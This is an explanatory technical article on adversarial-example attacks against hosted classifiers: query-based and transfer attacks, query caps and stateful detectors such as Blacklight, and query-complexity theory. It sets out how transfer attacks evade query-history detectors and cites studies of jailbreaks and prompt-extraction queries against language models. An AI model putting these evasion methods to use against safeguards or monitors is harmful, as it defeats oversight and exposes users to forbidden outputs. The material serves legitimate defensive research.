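# Transfer attacks and the limits of query-counting defenses

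## How query-counting defenses and transfer attacks work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine learning model gives a wrong or forbidden output. In the textbook case, an attacker changes the pixel values of a cat photo by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that recognized the cat in the original returns some other label. With a language model, the altered input can be a request with a jailbreak suffix, which is text added to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give.

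Companies host many of these models as online services. Customers send inputs and get answers, while the model's weights (the learned numbers that fix its behavior) stay on the company's servers. In a query-based attack, someone who wants to fool a hosted model, called the target model, repeatedly sends it altered inputs and uses each answer to improve the next try. Defenders have built systems that limit or inspect these queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead does the searching on their own computer, using another model called the surrogate model, and sends the target only the finished input. This leaves query-counting defenses with very few queries to count or inspect.

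### Limits, goals and access

Much of the research concerns images, where the definitions are exact. The attacker adds a change δ to an original image x and must keep the size of δ within a perturbation limit ε. Size often means the largest change to any pixel value, written ‖δ‖∞, or the Euclidean length of the whole change, written ‖δ‖₂. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, no pixel value may change by more than a twentieth of its range.

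*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, distinguishes two goals. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives the altered image any wrong label. A targeted attack, which is harder, succeeds only when the model returns the wrong label that the attacker chose in advance.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to move the model toward the error they want and how strongly each change affects the result. Finding an adversarial example is then routine optimization. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs. Some services return a confidence score for every label, others return scores for the top few, and others return only a label.

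### Why searching by query produces near-copies

An attacker without the weights can still estimate the gradient by experiment: nudge the image, send it, and check whether the score for the desired label went up. Doing this one pixel value at a time is expensive, since a color image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 of them. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, perturbed the whole image at once instead. They drew n random noise patterns u₁ … uₙ, scaled them by a small number σ, and sent two queries for each pattern, one with the noise added and one with it subtracted. The estimate weights each pattern by the difference it made to the score P(y) of the desired label y:

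g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(y | x + σuᵢ) − P(y | x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

The attacker takes a small step in the direction of g, limits any pixel change that exceeds ε, and repeats the process from the new image. The noise has to be weak because a gradient describes the slope at one point, and distant images carry little information about it. So every query is a slightly noisy copy of the same photograph. Against a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on 99.2% of targeted attempts, with a median of 11,550 queries per image. At 50 queries per gradient estimate, that is enough for 231 steps.

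When the service returned only a label, the attackers had to substitute for the missing score by testing how well the desired label held up under random noise. Each substitute score required a batch of queries, and the median number of queries rose to 2.7 million.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced another method for the label-only case, the Boundary Attack. It starts from an image that already gets the wrong label, which can be random static for an untargeted attack or any picture of the desired class for a targeted one. The attack then moves gradually toward the original image. At each step it tries a small sideways move that keeps the distance to the original constant, then a small move inward, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. If far fewer than half of the sideways moves keep the wrong label, the attack shortens them.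 The resulting path follows the decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible images where the model's label changes. The label alone is informative only there, because a small change to an image anywhere else leaves its label the same.

The early queries of a Boundary Attack closely resemble one another, even though they may look nothing like the original photograph. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) gave two general reasons to expect this: each iteration moves the image only a little and needs a cluster of sample points around the current image. They proposed detecting attacks by looking for this similarity between queries.

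### Caps and stateful defenses

The simpler defense is to cap the number of queries each customer can make. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), which introduced a more efficient label-only attack, treats the number of queries such an attack needs as the direct measure of how serious it is, which makes a cap a natural defense. Prices act as a soft cap. In 2018 the image-recognition company Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so Ilyas and colleagues estimated that a million-query attack would cost about $2,400.

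A query cap is hard to choose because some attacks need few queries. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), reports that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000, and Suya and colleagues describe attacks that find many untargeted examples in fewer than 100 when the service returns all its scores. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 2.7 million above, which is for a targeted attack with labels only. A cap of 50 queries would inconvenience many honest customers. The cap also applies to each account separately, so an attacker can get more queries by opening more accounts.

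A stateful defense stores past queries and judges each new one in their light, so it can leave a heavy user alone as long as the inputs differ. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, break such systems into components, four of which do the detecting:

- A feature extractor turns each query into a compact description, so that two versions of one photograph get nearly the same description. Raw pixels serve badly here. Chen and colleagues found that a slight rotation or shift changes pixel distances enough for an attacker to slip past, and they trained a neural network to produce the descriptions instead.
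- A query store holds the descriptions for a limited time, either per account or for the whole service.
- A similarity test measures how far the new query lies from its nearest neighbors in the store. The design of Chen and colleagues averages the distance to the k nearest and compares it with a threshold. They set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images.
- A response follows when the distance is too small. The service can reject the query or ban the account.

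When a defense responds with a ban, the attacker's cost depends on how many accounts they use up before they succeed. That cost is low if accounts are cheap, so later designs such as Blacklight keep one store for all customers and reject individual queries instead. Similar queries can also be innocent. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, note that near-identical stills from a surveillance camera can set off an alarm with no attacker present.

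### Transfer in three steps

In a transfer attack, the attacker first chooses a surrogate model. They can download a public model that does a similar job, train one on similar data, or use several together so that the adversarial input depends less on the quirks of any one model.

The attacker then optimizes the input against the surrogate. Because the attacker has the surrogate's weights, they can compute its exact gradient without querying the target. The fast gradient sign method, an early and very simple method, computes the gradient of the surrogate's error once and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the error. Stronger methods take many small steps. The attacker can run thousands of these steps, and the company that hosts the target cannot observe any of them.

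The attacker then sends the result to the target. The transfer rate is the share of such inputs that succeed on the first attempt. Suya and colleagues attribute it to how closely the surrogate's decision boundaries match the target's and how well the optimization finds changes that generalize beyond the surrogate.

Transfer between models surprised people when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported it alongside adversarial examples themselves. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks on separate halves of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and altered images to fool a network from one half. A network trained on the other half got 5.9% of those images wrong, and 43% when the changes were larger. Random noise of the same two sizes caused error rates of only 2.4% and 2.7%, so the network was responding to the particular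 pattern of the change and not just to a degraded picture. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) found that adversarial examples often transfer even between models with different architectures or training sets, provided both models do the same task.

The usual explanation for transfer is that models trained for the same task learn the same features. Some of these features predict the label well in ordinary data, but a tiny change to the input can reverse them. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) ties transfer to these non-robust features. If two models rely on the same one, a change that reverses it misleads both.

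Models don't necessarily share the same weaknesses, though. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a test with two simple classifiers, one linear and one quadratic, that learned to tell one handwritten digit from another. Adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. On specially altered data, both classifiers remained easy to fool, but by different changes, and fooling both at once required combining two separate perturbations. So a low transfer rate doesn't show that a model is robust, because the attacker's surrogate may just have different weaknesses.

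Targeted transfer is even harder than untargeted transfer because the change must move the image into the same wrong region in both models, not just out of the correct one.

### Two logs for the same photograph

Suppose an attacker wants a hosted classifier to label one photograph of a delivery van as an ambulance, and the service caps each account at 1,000 queries. The query-based attack below uses the median query count that Ilyas and colleagues measured for targeted attacks with access to the classifier's scores. The transfer attack uses a surrogate that the attacker downloaded.

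| | Query-based attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the service's log | 11,550 images of the van, almost identical | one image of the van |
| Cap of 1,000 queries per account | fills eleven accounts and needs a twelfth | never comes into play |
| Stateful defense with a shared store | can match queries from the first few near-copies onward | finds no earlier van to compare |

The left-hand column shows the case these defenses were made for. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) observes that a query-based attacker must submit at least two similar images, and its system detected most of the attacks tested within two to six queries. The right-hand column contains a single photograph of a van, which many ordinary customers might also submit. A detector could still examine that image for signs of tampering, but that is a different kind of defense and doesn't use query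 history.

Chen and colleagues said that monitoring a sequence of queries cannot, by definition, detect an attack that doesn't use one. They suggested pairing their detector with ensemble adversarial training, in which the defender trains the target on adversarial examples made on several other models so that it resists transferred ones. The protection against transfer attacks then comes entirely from this training, not from the query log.

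The right-hand log stays this short only if the attacker submits no other version of the photograph. An attacker who first submits the untouched photograph to check its label adds a near-copy to the store, as does one who sends another version of the same van after a failed attempt. A strict test might flag the second image, while one that averages over dozens of neighbors probably would not. Ali, Azad and colleagues note in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that transfer attackers, too, may need several queries to improve their odds, and that nobody has yet systematically evaluated stateful defenses against transfer attacks. An attacker who will settle for any photograph can avoid submitting near-copies by switching to a new photograph after each failure.

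### Surrogates trained on the target's answers

The literature uses "transfer attack" for two procedures that look different to the defender. In a strict zero-query attack, the attacker sends the target nothing before the finished input. Suya and colleagues call this "no interactive access" and give the example of malware that has to get past a victim's scanner its author cannot test it on. In the other procedure, the attacker first queries the target to collect labels and trains the surrogate on them.

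The best-known early demonstration is of the second kind. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep learning service. They drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad, had the target label them, and trained a surrogate on the labels. They then made a new image from each existing one by shifting its pixels in the direction to which the surrogate's output was most sensitive, and had the target label the new images too. The collection doubled each round and reached 6,400 images after six rounds. With ε at 0.3, the target misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made on this surrogate, and 84.24% of those made on a surrogate that started from 150 MNIST test images. A change of 0.3 leaves a digit readable but is clearly visible. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow later reduced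 the number of queries to 800 by extending only a random sample of the images in each round. Models hosted by Amazon and Google still misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the resulting adversarial examples.

All of these attacks required queries to the target model. A query cap would have counted every label request, and a similarity test might have detected that each hand-drawn digit had 63 altered versions. But the attacker makes these queries only once. Papernot and colleagues altered 10,000 test images with their surrogates, so the 6,400 training queries come to less than one per image, and those queries need not resemble the images the attacker later alters. Success rates for attacks that never query the target are a cleaner test of what a query-counting defense can miss.

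### What the transfer rate leaves to defend

A service has to answer a customer's first query, so if the transfer rate is p, even a limit of one query per customer leaves the attacker with a success rate of p. A perfect query limit therefore protects at most one image in ten when p is 0.9, but could protect up to 99 in 100 when p is 0.01. How much protection a limit gives in practice depends on the value of p for real models and real attack goals.

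The attacker must also decide whether to use more queries on the inputs that fail to transfer. More queries might make these inputs succeed, and a hybrid attack, which combines a surrogate with queries to the target, may need far fewer than a search from scratch. But the defender can count every additional query. Whether adding queries is worthwhile depends on how many the surrogate saves, how quickly the defense reacts, and what the attacker loses when it does.

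## Theory: what a query limit can guarantee

An attacker limited to one query can succeed only as often as attacks built on the surrogate transfer to the target. Real services allow more queries, so the theory has to relate the number of queries to the attacker's chance of success. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) proves a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs, which depends on how well an attacker can do with none.

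### Query complexity

The setting is a two-label classifier that a learning algorithm produces from a random training sample. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm, the data distribution and the right label for every input. Only the training sample and any random choices made in training are secret.

The attacker sends up to q inputs to the classifier and gets a yes-or-no answer to each. The attacker must then commit, without further access, to a perturbation rule, a function that specifies a change of Euclidean length at most ε for every possible input. The rule's score is the share of natural inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the rule changes them. The attack succeeds on a classifier if the rule scores at least half the maximum that someone with the weights could reach. The query complexity is the smallest q with which some attacker succeeds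 on at least 99% of the classifiers that training might produce.

The attacker makes these queries only once, and the resulting rule then applies to any number of inputs. Głuch and Urbanke based this model on the attack by Papernot, Jha and colleagues, which trains a surrogate on the target's answers. The model doesn't directly describe attacks that run a new search for each photograph. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) instead lets the number of queries depend on how many inputs the attacker wants to alter. Głuch and Urbanke note that this version also requires the attacker to find an adversarial example wherever one exists.

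If the attacker knew the training sample and training involved no randomness, they could rebuild the exact model and would need no queries. Any guarantee in this theory therefore comes from what the attacker doesn't know about training.

### The bound and its proof

Let s be the highest probability, over everything random in training, that one fixed perturbation rule succeeds. Let κ be the share of trained models on which the attacker may fail, which is 0.01 in the definition above. Theorem 1 of the paper is then

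queries ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / s)

The paper's bound uses "log" without a base, but the proof requires base 2. The attacker's first query is always the same, and each later query depends only on the answers so far. The whole strategy is therefore a tree that branches in two at each query, and each path ends in one fixed rule. With q queries there are at most 2^q paths. Each rule succeeds on at most a share s of the trained models, so together they cover at most 2^q · s. The attacker needs to cover 1 − κ, so 2^q · s ≥ 1 − κ, and taking logarithms gives the bound q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s). Głuch and Urbanke get the same formula from entropy. In successful runs, no single endpoint has a probability above s/(1 − κ), so identifying the endpoint takes at least log₂((1 − κ)/s) yes-or-no questions on average.

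With κ at 0.01, and rounding up to whole queries, the guarantees are small:

| Best fixed rule succeeds on this share of trained models (s) | Queries the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.000001 | 20 |

A natural logarithm would have given 14 in the last row.

The guarantee also depends heavily on short answers. If each reply is one of 1,000 labels, the tree branches in up to 1,000 directions at each query, and the same counting argument guarantees only 2 queries instead of 20. A confidence score with many digits has so many possible values that the argument guarantees at most one query.

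Measured attacks need more queries than that, but they need fewer when the replies reveal more. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) attacked seven language models with jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden instructions, and attempts to recover text that the model had been trained to forget. Attacks that adapted to the replies needed about a thousand queries when the model returned only its answer, about a hundred when it also returned its raw scores for each word, and a few dozen when it showed its written reasoning. Attacks that only kept rephrasing the request didn't use the scores and gained nothing from them.

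### Why s is a zero-query success probability

With no queries, the tree has a single endpoint because the attacker must commit to one rule without contacting the target. The best possible chance that this rule works is s. An attacker who knows the learning algorithm can look for such a rule by training many surrogates and keeping one that fools most of them, which is a transfer attack. Theorem 1 thus converts resistance to zero-query attacks into a guaranteed number of queries.

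A small s guarantees security for only a few queries. Rearranging the proof shows that q queries can raise the attacker's success probability to at most 2^q · s, so each yes-or-no answer can at most double it. If s is one in a million, the bound is about 0.1% after ten queries but 52% after 19. Certifying a cap of 1,000 queries this way would require an s of about 10⁻³⁰¹, which only a mathematical proof could establish.

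Experiments can bound s only from below, because s describes the best possible rule, and a better rule than the ones tested may exist. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes a suitable experiment, in which researchers trained 102 networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, used two as surrogates, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other 100. The fraction of targets on which the examples reach at least half the white-box success rate estimates a lower bound on s. If they do so on 95 of the 100 targets, s is at least about 0.95, and Theorem 1 can guarantee no more than one query.

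A count like this can fall well short of s. The two surrogates in that experiment differed only in the random choices made during training, yet their transfer rates differed noticeably, so an attacker who tried many surrogates might find a better rule than either one provided. The targets also shared their training data, so the experiment covers only part of the randomness over which s is defined.

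### Why s is not the transfer rate

The transfer rate is the share of inputs on which an attack fools a given target, while s is the share of trained models on which a rule passes a threshold. Suppose that an attacker with the weights could fool each trained model on 80% of inputs, and that the threshold is half of that, or 40%. If the best rule fools every model on 35% of inputs, s is 0, even though more than a third of the transferred inputs work. If the best rule fools every model on 45% of inputs, s is 1. A ten-point difference in the transfer rate moves s across its whole range, partly because of the choice of one half for the threshold. Głuch and Urbanke note that their theorem holds for any other fraction.

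A company usually hosts one trained model, so a test against its service can measure a transfer rate but says little about s.

A small guarantee also doesn't show that an attack is easy. When s is 0.5, a fixed rule works on half of the trained models, but the other half might take millions of queries. The theorem guarantees only one query because its proof can't rule out an attack that needs few queries, but the proof doesn't provide such an attack. A successful rule may also exist without anyone being able to find it, since the definition gives the attacker unlimited computing power. The guarantee is therefore conservative for a defender, because real attackers need at least as many queries as the theorem guarantees.

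### Nearest neighbors and quadratic networks

Głuch and Urbanke worked out the bound for two artificial tasks. In the first, the data lie on two parallel line segments in the plane, one for each class. A nearest-neighbor classifier stores its training points and gives a new input the label of the closest one. Where the stored points on one segment leave a wide gap, a small push toward the other segment gives an input in the gap the wrong label. Finding one gap reveals almost nothing about where the others are, so an attacker has to search the whole length. The number of queries the attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training points.

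That result uses a stricter definition of success. The attacker must reach a fraction 1 − λ of the white-box score, where λ depends on the distance between the segments, but the theorem doesn't give its value. An attacker who wants only half the white-box score might need far fewer queries. Even without queries, an attacker can push every input straight toward the other segment and reach some of the gaps.

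The choice of learning algorithm matters a great deal on this task. If the classifier is a straight line that roughly separates the segments, the attacker can find two points on it by binary search, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the training set. A support vector machine, which places the line as far as possible from both classes, leaves no room for small perturbations once it has enough data. Its query complexity is then zero, because the attacker only has to reach half of the maximum possible error, which is itself zero. A query complexity of zero can therefore describe either a model that a fixed rule defeats without queries or a model that nobody can attack.

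The second task has two concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier is a quadratic network, a small neural network that squares its internal values, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. In an experiment that Głuch and Urbanke cite, such a network with 500 input dimensions had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ on ordinary points, yet changes of length 0.18 could fool it on half of them. For models like this, accurate but fragile, they prove a bound that grows with accuracy:

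queries ≥ log₂(η / (3Cδ))

Here δ is the ordinary error rate and η is the white-box success rate. The constant C limits how much more error-prone any one point, including points within reach of a perturbation, may be across training runs. If C is 1, the guarantee for the network in the experiment covers 64 queries. That is modest for an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, and the assumption about C is only plausible for these networks.

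The paper argues for a bound proportional to d when the error rate is 1%. It proves this bound for a simplified model in which all the errors lie in one randomly placed cap of a sphere, again for an attacker who has to come close to white-box success. The claim that real quadratic networks are at least as hard to attack is a conjecture.

In the simplified model, an attack using a number of queries proportional to d reaches half the white-box score. The attacker picks random points on both spheres, asks for their labels and keeps the misclassified ones. The average of these points gives the direction of the cap, and the attacker pushes every later input that way. A low enough query limit would stop this attack, but a stateful defense that looks for near-copies would find none, because the queries are independent random points, which lie far apart in high dimensions.

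### What randomness in training adds

Random choices in training can raise the query complexity because they give the attacker more to find out. They do so only if they lower s, so a rule that works after one training run must tend to fail after another. Randomness gives no protection if every run leaves the same weak spots.

A defender can also add randomness to a finished classifier. Głuch and Urbanke describe a wrapper, based on random partitions of the input space, that works with any learning algorithm and at most doubles the ordinary error rate. If the classes lie a distance D apart and the attacker can make changes of length ε, the number of queries an attack is guaranteed to need is proportional to D/(ε√d). For the color images of 299 by 299 pixels in the earlier example, √d is about 518. Leaving aside the unstated constant, a guarantee of 100 queries would hold only for changes about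 51,800 times smaller than the distance between the classes.

### Derivation: the floor under a perfect detector

If the transfer rate for a given target and goal is t, a limit of one query can't bring the attacker's success rate below t. Neither can a perfect detector, which stops every search at its second query and never rejects a first query.

If an attacker with unlimited queries would succeed at rate a, and a transferred input succeeds on the first query at rate t, the detector can lower the attacker's success rate by at most a − t. If the detector also wrongly rejects a share f of ordinary first queries, the attacker's minimum success rate falls from t to t(1 − f), assuming that the transferred input looks no more suspicious than an ordinary one. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the difference is negligible.

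To lower the floor, a defender has to change the model or inspect individual inputs. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) describes a learning task for which this isn't always possible. Points on a circle are labeled by which side of a hidden line they fall on, and half of the data arrive encrypted in a form that still allows computation. The attacker learns roughly where the line runs, picks a point close to it and sends that point encrypted. A defender with limited computing power can't tell it from any other encrypted point and mislabels it more often than usual. Such inputs fool every defender whose computing budget is below roughly the square of the attacker's.

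To "fool" the model here, an attack only has to more than double the normal error rate. The task is also artificial, and Głuch and colleagues show that any task with this property must contain something like cryptography. They rule out such attacks when the possible labeling rules have a bounded VC dimension, a measure of complexity equal to the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. In that case, a defense exists that either labels the inputs correctly or detects the attack. These results don't settle what is possible for photographs or text.

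### Derivation: several independent candidates

An attacker whose first input fails can prepare another one on the surrogate, without learning anything from the failure. If each of k candidates succeeds independently with probability t, all of them fail with probability (1 − t)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − t)^k

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for language models that make repeated attempts at one problem. If t is 2%, the attacker has an 18% chance of at least one success with 10 candidates and a 64% chance with 50. A cap that looks strict against an attack needing thousands of queries can therefore still give a weak transfer attack a good chance of success.

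Candidates made from the same input often don't succeed or fail independently. They may rely on the same feature of the surrogate, and if the target doesn't share it, they all fail. Some inputs are also harder to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed early and later attempts go to the hard ones, so the average success rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give an exact formula for one kind of variation. They assume that the success probability of each harmful request comes from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The probability that all k attempts on a request fail is then

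Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large k this falls in proportion to k^(−α), so a small α means slow progress. The table applies the formula to cases that all have the same average first-attempt success rate of 2%.

| How chances vary between inputs | 10 candidates | 50 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
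| Not at all: 2% for every input | 18% | 64% | nearly 100% |
| Moderately (α = 1, β = 49) | 17% | 51% | 95% |
| Widely (α = 0.1, β = 4.9) | 11% | 22% | 42% |
| Completely: 2% of inputs always work, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Schaeffer and colleagues found such variation when they reanalyzed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the simple formula predicts, but on most models the average over requests fell much more slowly. The exception was a small Llama 3 model, which was jailbroken on every request within the allowed attempts and so had no hard cases to slow the average.

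First-attempt success rates can rank attacks in the wrong order for repeated attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues found that one jailbreak method was less successful than another on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Using 100 attempts per request, their prediction method estimated the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of under two percentage points, while a naive estimate was off by twelve. The attempts in both papers were queries to the target, so the figures aren't transfer rates, but the same arithmetic applies to transfer attacks.

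An attacker who will accept any success can avoid the slowdown by using each candidate on a new input. If the inputs are drawn independently, the chance that all k candidates fail is exactly (1 − t)^k, however much the inputs differ in difficulty. But switching inputs doesn't help with uncertainty about the target. If half of all targets have a transfer rate of 4% and the other half are immune, the average is still 2%, but at least one of 50 candidates succeeds only 44% of the time.

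### Detection against false alarms

A stateful defense's similarity threshold limits how well it can stop near-copies. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) analyzed the choice of threshold in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Their attacker sends an image x and then x + δ, where δ is random noise of standard deviation β in every pixel value. The defense flags the second query if its features lie within a distance τ of the first query's features. It raises a false alarm when the features of two unrelated natural images are that close. A larger τ catches more noisy copies but also raises more false alarms.

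To turn this into a bound, they assume that the feature extractor stretches the distance between any two images by a factor between K_L and K_U. If M is the average distance between two natural images and α_fp the false alarm rate, their main result is equivalent to

detection rate ≤ probability that ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − α_fp)

A lower false alarm rate or stronger noise shrinks the right-hand side, but the bound is very loose. K_U is at least as large as K_L, so the limit on detection falls appreciably below 100% only when the noise is longer than the average distance between two unrelated images. Gradient estimation uses far weaker noise than that. A second bound, for a simple detector that rounds pixel values, is also loose, because its proof uses the chance that every pixel value lands in a different bin instead of the much larger chance that at least one does.

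In the same paper, Hooda and colleagues tested this trade-off experimentally, using the feature extractors of Blacklight and of PIHA, a detector that compares compact fingerprints of images, on ImageNet and on a collection of tiny photographs. At every noise level, a higher detection rate came with more false alarms, and stronger noise worsened the trade-off for the defender. On ImageNet, both detectors performed worse once β exceeded 0.01. Stronger noise also made the attack harder, because the gradients estimated from it were less effective at pushing the model toward an error.

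The theorem defines false alarms for a pair of images, but a real service compares each query with every stored image. If the comparisons were independent, a service with a million stored images and a false alarm rate of one in a million per pair would flag about 63% of honest queries. To flag only 0.1%, it would need a rate of about one in a billion per pair.

This trade-off applies only to attackers who query, because the detection rate is defined for a noisy copy of an image already in the store. A zero-query attacker's input has no original in the store. If the altered photograph resembles past queries no more than an honest customer's photograph does, the defense flags it as often as it flags honest customers. Raising τ enough to catch half of these inputs would also reject half of all ordinary queries.

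## Experiments on detectors that look for similar queries

Every stateful defense compares a new query with earlier ones, and published designs differ widely in how many earlier queries they need. The 2019 detector by Chen and colleagues raises no alarm until it has stored 50 queries.

### An alarm that needs 50 neighbors

Chen and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, whose photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels. Their similarity encoder began as a small network that classified these photographs with 76% accuracy. They replaced its last layer with one that describes each image by 256 numbers, and then trained it on pairs. When the pair was a photograph and a slightly rotated, shifted, brightened or otherwise altered copy of it, training pulled the two descriptions e₁ and e₂ together. When the pair was two different photographs, training pushed the descriptions apart until they were a distance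 m from each other. The penalties were

‖e₁ − e₂‖² for a photograph and its copy

max(0, m² − ‖e₁ − e₂‖²) for two different photographs

with m = √10.

The detector averages over the k nearest stored queries from the same account. A larger k allows a higher threshold at the same false alarm rate, because an ordinary photograph may have one or two lookalikes but rarely dozens, but it also delays the first possible alarm. The usable threshold rose steeply up to about k = 50 and then leveled off, so Chen and colleagues chose 50.

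The false alarm rate of 0.1% was low compared with the rate of about 5% accepted in some earlier work on detecting adversarial inputs. Even 0.1% may be too high if a false alarm leads to a ban. If the rate held for every account, a customer who sent 1,000 unrelated photographs would have a 63% chance of being banned. The true risk is probably lower, because the 0.1% applies to a store filled with the whole training set, and a single customer's history contains fewer similar images.

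The attackers in the main experiments received only labels and could change each pixel value by at most 0.05. The query and detection counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation (NES), targeted | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES with disguised queries, targeted | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
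| Surrogate trained around one photograph, untargeted | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

After each alarm, the service bans the account and clears its stored queries, so the next alarm can come no sooner than 51 queries later. The first two attacks averaged almost exactly 51 queries per detection, which means the detector caught nearly every new account as early as it could. In the third attack, a second neural network altered each query so that it looked different but usually kept its label. This raised the average to about 138 queries per detection, but an attacker would still have needed about 97 accounts to attack one image.

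Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of avoiding every alarm with a single account. If the service stored each customer's last 10,000 queries, the attacker could send unrelated images to push the attack queries out of the store. At the $1.50 per thousand images that Google charged then, one adversarial example would cost about $1,500, compared with about $20 without the detector. A transferred image requires only one query, which would cost 0.15 cents.

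### A surrogate trained around one photograph

The last row of the table comes from an attack that used a surrogate but also queried the target. The attacker made many versions of the photograph with strong noise added, had the target label them, and trained a small surrogate network on the results. The noise was strong enough that, on average, these versions would not count as near-copies. The attacker also trained on lightly altered versions without querying them, assuming they had the same label as the original. The attacker then optimized an adversarial example on the surrogate and sent it to the target.

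The targeted version never worked, because random noise around a photograph rarely produced images with the desired label. The untargeted version succeeded on only 14% of photographs, even though Chen and colleagues gave the attacker the best noise level, which a real attacker would have to guess. The 82 detections also understate how many accounts an attacker would need, because they leave out failed attempts. If failed attempts set off as many alarms as successful ones, each success would use up about 590 accounts.

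This surrogate had to learn the target's behavior from noisy copies of a single picture. A surrogate trained on ordinary photographs needs none of these queries, and it did far better in another test by the same researchers, described below.

### Blacklight: one match is enough

Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to raise an alarm when a new query matches just one earlier query from any customer. Comparing every image with millions of others would normally take too long, so Blacklight reduces each image to a short fingerprint:

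1. It rounds the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, to steps of 50. Most very small changes disappear.
2. It writes the values in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and so gives 3,053 overlapping windows. For the larger ImageNet pictures, the window is 50 values long.
3. It turns each window, together with a secret random value, into a hash, a number that changes completely if anything in the window changes.
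4. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50.

Two images that share most of their windows also share most of their top hashes. Blacklight flags a query if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match those of one stored image. An attacker who doesn't know the secret value can't predict which windows will be in the fingerprint. Blacklight's lookup time stays about the same as the store fills, while the 2019 detector's search time grows with every stored query.

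Li and colleagues ran both detectors on CIFAR-10 against the same five attacks. Blacklight flagged at least 96% of the queries in four of them and 69% in the Boundary Attack. The older detector flagged less than 2%, which follows almost directly from its design of one alarm in every 51 queries (1.96%). Li and colleagues also tested whether the attacks succeeded, assuming that accounts were free and that the service only rejected flagged queries. Between 78% and 100% of attacks succeeded against the older detector, and none succeeded against Blacklight within 100,000 queries. This comparison is a little unfair to the older detector, because Chen and colleagues relied on accounts costing money.

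Blacklight needed 19 to 48 queries to detect the Boundary Attack, compared with two to seven for the other attacks. The defender has to empty the store periodically, and Li and colleagues suggest doing this daily. An attacker could pause after each rejection and resume after the next reset, but even the fastest attack would then take about three years per image.

Attacks that adapt their queries have since defeated these detectors too. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues raised attack success from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a low-query attack that Blacklight never detected.

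### From ten queries to one

Li and colleagues expected attacks to become more efficient, so they tested how well Blacklight detects shorter ones. They took recorded attacks on the CIFAR-10 model and kept only 500, 100, 50 or 10 evenly spaced queries from each. The table gives the share of shortened attacks that Blacklight detected.

| Attack | 500 queries | 100 queries | 50 queries | 10 queries |
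|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES with confidence scores | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| NES with labels only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 90% | 89% | 48% |
| ECO (searches a discrete set of changes) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |

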